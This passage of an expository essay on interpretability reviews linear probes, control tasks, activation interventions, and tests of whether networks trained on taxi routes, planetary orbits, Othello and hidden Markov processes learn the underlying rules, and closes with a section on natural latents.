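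Pimentel and colleagues tested eleven languages, and in six of them BERT's activations did slightly worse than the baseline. If the activations identify the word, they hold at least as much information as the word alone, so the probe must have failed to extract some of it. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a reason to study how easy information is to extract.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with control tasks. Its probe got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Random tags depend only on the word, and the activations hold the word's identity, so a probe that extracts information well can also score well on the control task.

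A linear probe is a reasonable way to test whether the next layer could easily pick up a quantity, because layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations. The control should preserve any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a particular activation would lead a model to the right answer. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The probes still beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

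### What a failed probe can mean

Sevetlidis lists four explanations for a failed probe: the information is absent, the probe is too simple, it had too little data, or its training went wrong. The linear probe on the 20 bits is too simple. A probe that memorizes strings is complex enough but would need far more data. After training on 10,000 of the roughly one million possible strings, it would recognize about 1 percent of test strings, guess the rest, and be right about 50.5 percent of the time.

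The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a decoder-only transformer rarely lacks information about a quantity that the prompt determines. Other networks can discard information. The narrow classifiers, for example, discarded details that their loss didn't require.

A probe can also fail because its training cases were too similar. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the size of a number from the activations of Mistral 7B, a small language model. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation accounted for more than 99.8 percent of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale). But a probe trained only on decimals accounted for 56 percent when tested on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 34 percent. Someone with only the decimal probe might wrongly conclude that Mistral's activations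 contain little information about the size of numbers in scientific notation.

### Changing the activations to test for use

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a network that predicts house prices stores the floor area and the number of bedrooms, and its forecast is 3,000 times the floor area. A probe can read the number of bedrooms perfectly. But if a researcher changes the stored number of bedrooms from 3 to 5 and runs the rest of the network, the forecast stays the same, so the network isn't using that number.

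Researchers intervene on real networks in three main ways. Ablation removes part of the activations, steering adds a fixed vector that pushes the activations towards a chosen value, and patching copies in activations from a run on a different input. In each case, researchers measure how much the output changes and compare this with the effect of a random edit of about the same size.

Using an early version of this check, called amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the network's task depends on that property, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Newer experiments have found mismatches in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the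 parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

Intervention effects can also differ greatly between models with similar probe results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested two models that handle both text and images, and found an informative probe in each. Intervening along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but the effect in BAGEL, −7.3 points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

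A network may use a quantity for a purpose other than the one the researcher has in mind. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility for models that write stories. If a probe can read a later event from the activations, the model may be planning that event, or it may only be holding information that helps it choose the current word and happens to predict the event.

### How an intervention can mislead

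Suppose the price network holds two copies of the number of bedrooms, and its forecast depends only on the second. A researcher who finds the first copy with a probe might erase that copy, see no change in the forecast, and wrongly conclude that the network ignores bedrooms. To guard against this, she can train a new probe after the erasure to check whether any trace of the number remains. A linear probe could still miss a copy that is stored nonlinearly, just as it would miss the parity of 20 bits.

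Removing too much causes the opposite error. Larger houses tend to have more bedrooms, so a researcher who erases everything that helps predict the number of bedrooms will also erase much of the information about floor area. The forecast will change even if the network never uses the number of bedrooms. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, citing Canby and others, say that a removal has to be both complete and selective.

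An intervention can also create activations that the network never produces by itself. If a researcher sets the floor area to 30 square metres and the bedrooms to 12, the network may give a bizarre forecast because it was never trained on such a house. That forecast is poor evidence of how it treats bedrooms in real houses. Patching reduces this risk because it copies activations from a real input, but they may still be inconsistent with the activations around them. Some steering methods penalize edits that change the model's predicted next words too much. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this penalty as a way to keep the activations realistic.

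A weak effect is ambiguous too. Later layers may restore what an edit removed. The direction from which a probe best decodes a quantity may also differ from the direction the network uses. If so, pushing along the probe's direction will have little effect even if the quantity matters a lot.

### Experiments on language models

These experiments need access to activations, so most of them use open-weight models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven such models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes on the activations picked the larger number 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, while the models answered correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time.

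Two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, almost always named the second number, whatever the numbers were, so we can tell without an intervention that the comparison had almost no effect on their answers. But the test was uneven, because the probes were trained on many labelled comparisons while the models saw a single worked example. After ordinary training on the task, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, so they may have lacked practice at answering this kind of question more than any deeper ability to use what they had computed. GPT-4.1, a much larger model that Yuchi and colleagues couldn't probe, got 94.2 percent right without such training.

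Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested for a more serious failure. They gave 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of these described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent. Yet a linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2 percent of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

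That gap is probably overstated. The two figures measure different things, and the 45 percent comes from a keyword search that missed many adequate warnings; a better search raised it to 72.9 percent. The probe may also have used authorship as a shortcut. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the physicians' writing from the patients' would score about 83 percent on the same ranking test without any medical information.

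Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the information. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught, but this changed none of its hazard decisions. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But changing random features had no effect either, so it's also possible that the method was too weak to change anything.

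Steering worked better. It pushed the model's activations along the direction in which activations for caught hazards differed from those for missed ones. A weak push corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 5 of the 65 correct warnings, about the same as a push in a random direction. A push ten times as strong corrected 19 and spoiled 4. No random direction was tested at that strength, but at half that strength the chosen direction did better than a random one. The model's decisions therefore depend at least partly on something along this direction, although most of the missed hazards stayed missed.

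Tiwari, Davis and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions wrongly and examined a probe for truth in its activations. They ranked the features from a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists.

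Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The edits were small, and the model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown.

The shared features had an advantage, since Tiwari, Davis and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2 percent for the shared features against 8.5 percent for those that only the probe relied on, with random features still at 1 percent. So the features that only the probe relied on affected the answer, but less than you would expect from the probe's weights.

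*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares an intervention with what would have happened if the encoded information had really been different. In the paper's simplest game, a model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions. The opponent picks each action with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. A linear probe reads an estimate of that probability from the model's activations just before it acts.

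Sobotka and colleagues steered a model's activations towards a different opponent and checked whether it then played more as it does against a real opponent of that kind. It did in about 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In a poker game, steering one of the models towards a stronger card in its opponent's hand had an effect close to chance. The models seem to use the information only weakly, though the effects could also be small because the probe's direction poorly matched the one the models use.

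A second test avoids that uncertainty because it doesn't change the activations. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the probe's estimate and compared its payoff with the payoff from the model's own play. The action based on the probe's estimate had a higher payoff in about 95 percent of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, using the estimate would have achieved 96.2 percent of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true probabilities.

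A linear probe on the raw record of the game estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe on the model's activations, since the estimate is close to a count of the opponent's past actions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had worked out the strategy and then ignored it. The probe on the activations did clearly better for quantities that are harder to compute from the record, such as the game's equilibrium, so the model had done some of the computation for those.

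Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt, which changed the models' actions much more than steering did but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. So a model can have accurate, accessible information and respond to it, but still lose to a simple rule that uses the same information well.

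## Testing whether a good predictor has learned the rule behind its data

Suppose a network predicts a system as well as the system's true law does. It's tempting to conclude that the network has learned the law, but planetary motion shows why this doesn't follow. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer who has fitted the ellipse can predict the planet's position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law for the force between a planet and the sun:

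*F* = *G* *m₁* *m₂* / *r*²

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. For an undisturbed planet, the ellipse and Newton's law give almost the same forecasts, so we can't tell from the forecasts which one a forecaster used. But if a passing star pulled the planet off course, Newton's law would still give the planet's path from the star's mass and position, while the old ellipse would be wrong.

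Two predictors that give the same answers on the test cases get the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the conditions, for example by forcing a route planner to take detours, or by giving the predictors a new task that depends on the rule behind the original data.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used taxi routes, where the rule to learn is the street map. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and computed routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One data set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers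 from scratch to predict the next direction, without showing them the map.

The networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases. On new pairs of origin and destination, the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 percent of the time.

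Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned a game's rules, because a network that is right in nearly every position may have learned almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it has no information about the board. They also prove that a network has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves in every position.

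Their own tests use longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination leave the taxi in the same state, so a network with the right map should allow the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how often it does. If two routes lead to different states, some continuation, possibly many turns long, is legal after one and illegal after the other. The distinction score measures what share of these continuations the network gets right.

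They also tested detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
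| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When one turn in a hundred was replaced, almost a third of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths failed. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, but it still failed the compression test half the time.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by this network's routes. Their algorithm added false streets only when real ones couldn't account for a route. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and jumped over other streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they took correct routes, corrupted random turns at the network's error rate, and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map. However, the comparison assumes that a network with a good map would make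 errors at random points, and later work found that this network's errors don't occur at random points.

### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

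They then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalize when a few examples leave many possibilities open. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a new task. It doesn't read the activations, as the probes in earlier sections do. It works like this:

1. Choose a candidate rule and work out which inputs it places in the same state.
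2. Make a small data set in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on that data set.
4. Record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
5. Repeat with many such data sets and compare the predictions.

When the outputs are yes or no, the method uses two quantities:

*R* = P(same prediction | same state)

*D* = P(different predictions | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both *R* and *D* so that 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 is perfect. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always predicts "yes" scores perfectly on *R* but fails completely on *D*.

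For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The outputs were linear functions of the state, and the network was compared with a predictor that received the true state. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. It did poorly on our own solar system after training on 1 percent of the true forces there. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including these:

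| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | *m₁* *m₂* / *r*² |
| Second sample | cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)) |
| Fourth sample | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m₁*) |
| Fifth sample | cos(cos(exp(*m₂*))) |

Two of these formulas don't contain the distance. A simple predictor given the true state led to Newton's formula every time, so the training examples were enough for a predictor that generalized from the right variables.

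Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems. The formulas may differ only because no short formula fitted the network's poor predictions.

The test also depended on the planet's mass, *m₁*, which the orbits barely reveal. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so a network can predict orbits perfectly with almost no information about *m₁*. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. The formula recovered from that experiment, *m₁* / exp(*r*), was still wrong, so missing information about *m₁* can't be the whole explanation.

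### Board positions in Othello

Networks trained on the board game Othello provide some of the best-known evidence that a predictor can learn the rule behind its data. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a new disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without seeing a board. A nonlinear probe could still read the board position from the network's activations with high accuracy. Editing the activations to match a different position also changed the moves the network predicted.

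*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed to read the board because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. The network records each square as belonging to the player whose turn it is, belonging to the opponent, or empty, rather than as black, white or empty. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is and whether that player is black, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from those two facts. With the new labels, linear probes worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they work even for a network with one layer.

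*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the edits to the activations as causal evidence that the network's moves depend on the encoded board. The training data also matter. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly generated games did well on compression and distinction and could handle detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on all three.

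The inductive-bias probe gave a less favourable result. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a random yes-or-no label and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples at a time. The fine-tuned networks were worse at distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on *D* for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Another network, fine-tuned to output the board itself, often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

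This suggests that the networks first learn as much about the board as they need to find the next move. But random labels are an odd test, because they penalize a network for treating similar boards alike, even though doing so would help on most real tasks. Training on Othello lowered the transformer's *D* from 0.84 to 0.62 and left *R* almost unchanged, but it also raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent on the new task of saying which player had more discs.

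Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the probe also do better on new tasks, but they report the correlations without signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are negative. For a task about the discs along the edge of the board, the correlation between accuracy and the combined score, *R*/(1 − *D*), is −0.96. Much of this correlation comes from one untrained network, which has the highest combined score and the lowest accuracy. The data therefore don't show that a good score on this probe predicts success on new tasks.

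### Belief states

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly, but other processes leave an observer uncertain about the current state. A hidden Markov process, for example, has an unseen state that changes at random and affects the symbols the process emits. An observer who knows how the process works can use these symbols to assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are her belief state, and she updates them by Bayes' theorem after every symbol.

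*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol encode belief states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. These points form a fractal pattern. A linear readout of the network's activations produced nearly the same pattern.

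A belief state can contain more information than the next prediction needs. For example, someone watching the repeating lamp may be sure that it will be off next but still need to remember where it is in its cycle to predict what follows. The study reports that its transformers' activations also contain information about the future beyond the next symbol.

The causal-state theorem requires a summary to keep such distinctions only if it forecasts the whole future, and these networks were trained to predict one symbol at a time. A likely reason they keep the distinctions anyway is that a transformer's later predictions can draw on activations from earlier positions, so training rewards storing information there before it affects a prediction.

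### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the network's activations that marks the intersection. By comparing activations with the average for each intersection, they identified the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

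They then tested whether the network uses this information. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, removed the direction for its true intersection and added the direction for another intersection one move away on a different side. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection. It chose that move in 8 percent of cases when they added a random intersection's direction instead, and never chose it when they made no edit.

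The network also encodes most of the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and fed the network a legal move, the correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6 percent of streets. In a separate test, linear probes found the correct next intersection 89.2 percent of the time. The researchers call this a highly faithful map, and it is far better than the reconstructed map suggested, though these tests leave some of the streets unconfirmed.

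If the map is good, the network's illegal turns need another explanation. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. Many of these mix-ups still produce legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

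The network's mistakes were more serious when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 more to go. Such states made up 0.1 percent of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of those in the rides for the map test. The network's mistakes therefore tended to occur under particular conditions, unlike the random mistakes in the comparison map.

Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same state. In every pair, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, but the network still failed the test on 94 pairs. It lost track of its position later, when the continuations took it into long, unfamiliar rides.

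Strengthening the correct intersection's signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. Losing track of the taxi therefore explains a good part of the failures, though compression remained well below 1.

The original conclusion is much better supported for networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy in one such network, and 17.1 percent in the network trained on noisy shortest paths. In both, probes found the correct next intersection less than a quarter of the time. A network trained only on efficient routes can predict them without learning much about how the rest of the city's streets connect.

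Changing the training objective helps too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained the network to also predict its own next internal state and reached a compression score of 0.71 on the random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found that this objective also improved how well probes could read the streets, from 81.9 to 94.8 percent in smaller networks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from a different change to training, but its detour test replaced only 1 percent of turns, a level that the original network trained on random walks had already handled almost perfectly.

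Failures like these can be misleading in other fields too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) notes that a video model may have learned a physical law even if it generates a video that violates that law.

### Changing the set-up to recover Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. Before training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its symbol accounted for only 86 percent of the variation. A network that represents the planets' positions imprecisely will struggle to compute the distance used in Newton's law.

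In a simpler experiment with points on a wave, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation roughly followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *N*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33)

where *R*² is the share explained, *N* is the number of training symbols and *V* is the number of bins. If the number of bins doubles, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally accurate map.

Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues show that small errors build up as the network makes forecasts from its own earlier forecasts. When they added noise to the training inputs, the network learned to cope with such errors, and ordinary numbers then worked better.

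But better forecasts still didn't produce Newton's law. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Positions the network sees | Linear readout of the force (*R*²) | Linear readout of the ellipse (*R*²) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network given 100 positions encoded the ellipse very precisely, as if it were fitting Kepler's curve and continuing it. The network given two positions encoded the force more precisely but predicted worse, because noise affects predictions from two positions more.

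The reason for choosing two positions comes from Newton's mechanics itself. For a short time step Δ, the planet's next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ) + Δ² *a*(*t*)

Here *r* is the planet's position vector and *a* is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that is given only the last two positions can't forecast well unless it computes something close to the acceleration.

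This assumption gives the network a good deal of help, though Liu and colleagues describe it as minimal. They knew in advance that two positions would be enough. Their simulated stars also all had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten and can't be worked out from two positions. A network would need more history to find the force there, but more history pushed these networks towards ellipses.

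### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) propose instead that fine-tuning damaged information the orbit network already had. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network and trained a linear probe to read the force. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

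| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The force was much easier to read from the frozen network than from the raw positions. A symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/*r*² term and an extra term that isn't in Newton's law. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance, but almost the same amount about mass.

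Internò and colleagues blame this partly on narrow data. Every system in their fine-tuning data had a star with the same mass as the Sun. Such narrow data could explain the first force experiment by Vafa and colleagues, but not the strange formulas, which came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Every network Internò and colleagues tested on a simulated supernova predicted poorly, and linear probes found almost no information about the total internal energy. After they fine-tuned the whole network, its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true energy. The network had evidently learned the task from the new examples, much as a large probe can memorize random tags.

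The two methods don't directly contradict each other, because the linear probe measures what information is easy to read from the frozen network, while the inductive-bias probe measures how the network generalizes when it learns something new. A network could contain a rough version of the force and still not use it when fine-tuned to predict forces.

So the strongest reading of the orbit result, that the network had learned nothing like Newton's law, no longer looks right. The original warning about accuracy still holds, because the network with the best forecasts in Liu and colleagues' experiment was the one that encoded ellipses. It's also unclear whether either orbit network uses the force it encodes, since the evidence for both comes from linear probes. Researchers could test this with an edit like the one that moved the taxi. If a network uses the force, changing the encoded value should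 bend the predicted orbit by the amount that Newton's law requires.

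## When two equally good predictors must share internal variables

Suppose two predictors give the same forecast for every possible input. They score equally under every loss function, and neither adds anything to the other when their forecasts are combined. They may still compute those forecasts in completely different ways.

Quine wrote about the scientific version of this problem in 1975. Observations count for or against a theory only through its predictions, so if two theories make all the same predictions, no observation can favour one over the other. One engineer might explain the repeating lamp by a wheel with three notches, and another by a circuit that counts to three. Both explanations predict off, off, on forever, so watching the lamp can't settle which is right. The engineers could open the lamp to find out, but when two theories make the same predictions about everything observable,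 there is nothing left to check. Neural networks are more like the lamp, because researchers can look inside them.

Two networks can make identical forecasts from different internal representations. Suppose a network's forecast is *c*(*h*(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is its representation. We can replace *h*(*x*) with *Mh*(*x*), where *M* is an invertible matrix, and change *c* to undo *M* first without affecting any forecast. We can also add coordinates to *h*(*x*) and have *c* ignore them.

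A network that stores a floor area of 100 and 3 bedrooms could instead store their sum, 103, and their difference, 97, which hold the same information. It could also store new information, such as the name of the dog. Requiring the network to be optimal doesn't rule out either change, since what Sevetlidis calls a Bayes-sufficient representation remains sufficient after both.

So identical forecasts don't by themselves guarantee that two predictors share a variable. With some extra conditions, they do.

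### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X1* and *X2*. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that accounts for what they do observe. Alice wants a guarantee that she could compute her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he happens to use. Three conditions matter:

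- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X1* and *X2*.
- **Mediation:** given the latent *L*, *X1* provides no further information about *X2*. In symbols, P(*X1*, *X2* | *L*) = P(*X1* | *L*) P(*X2* | *L*).
- **Redundancy:** *X1* alone determines the latent, and so does *X2* alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let *X1* and *X2* be the detailed states of two small regions that are far apart. Either region alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is at least approximately redundant. Given the temperature, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about the molecules in the other, so the temperature also mediates between the regions.

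The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let *L* be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable. In the exact case, the proof fits on one line:

H(*R* | *L*) = H(*R* | *L*, *X2*) = 0

The first step holds because *R* is a function of *X1*, and *X2* adds no information about *X1* given *L*. The second holds because *X2* determines *R*. Intuitively, the mediator *L* must contain any information that *X1* and *X2* share, and the redundant variable *R* consists entirely of shared information.

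A natural latent is redundant, so if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, Bob's must determine hers. For example, if Alice uses the temperature and Bob tracks every molecule, Bob can compute the temperature even if he has never thought about it.

Alice's latent also has to be natural for the guarantee to hold. Bob could use *X1* as his latent, because *X1* always mediates (once *X1* is known, *X2* adds no information about it). He could also use *X2*. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so *X1* alone must determine Alice's latent, and so must *X2* alone, which is the redundancy condition. Among latents that mediate, the natural ones are therefore exactly those that Alice can always translate from Bob's.

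If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's, and the two differ only in form, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, *X1* and *X2*, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between them. Any natural latent in the old theory is then a function of the new theory's latents. The new theory may predict better elsewhere, but both theories must make the same predictions about *X1* and *X2*. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network that beats a theory on those observations.

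The mediation condition is also easy to overlook. It applies to a particular variable in Bob's model, and a low loss doesn't show that it holds. A researcher who picks one layer of a network as Bob's latent has to check that the layer accounts for the whole relationship between *X1* and *X2*. Even if it does, Alice's variable may be hard to extract from the layer, and the network may never use it.

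### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare because they require some function of *X1* to always equal some function of *X2*, with no other connection between *X1* and *X2*. Even in the gas, the two regions would give very slightly different estimates of the temperature.

The theorem therefore has an approximate version, with errors in bits. Let ε*ₘ* be the information that *X1* still gives about *X2* for someone who has *L*. Let ε*ᵣ* be the largest uncertainty about *R* that remains after seeing only one of the observations. Then

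H(*R* | *L*) ≤ ε*ₘ* + 2ε*ᵣ*

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent given the bias. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this comes from coins whose bias is close to one half.

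The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave improving this bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise, which is possible because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The true figure is about 0.041 bits.

The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so it helps to group them. For example, treating a thousand rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as a thousand separate observations.

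### Two noisy copies of a bit

Alice's latent can seem like the obvious one even when Bob doesn't need it. For example, suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and *X1* and *X2* are copies of it, each flipped independently with 10 percent probability.

Alice's latent is the hidden bit, which mediates between the copies because their flips are independent. In her model, the copies match if neither or both have flipped, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

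Bob's latent is *X1*. In his model, *X1* is a fair bit, and *X2* is a copy of *X1* with an 18 percent chance of being flipped. Like Alice, he expects the two bits to match 82 percent of the time. He and Alice give the same probability to every combination of *X1* and *X2*, so no amount of data on these bits could favour either model.

But Bob's latent doesn't determine Alice's. If *X1* is 1, the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9, which leaves

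−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

of uncertainty, out of the 1 bit that Bob would have without *X1*. Someone who saw both copies would still have 0.258 bits of uncertainty on average. So Alice's variable may be the one that really produced the data, and an equally good predictor can still lack it.

The failure occurs because each observation gives so little evidence about the bit. Suppose instead that *X1* and *X2* each consist of 15 noisy copies of the hidden bit. Either batch alone leaves less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about it, so the bit is very nearly natural. Any latent that Bob uses to explain the relationship between the two batches must then determine Alice's bit to within 0.0004 bits.

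### Two networks that draw the same skull

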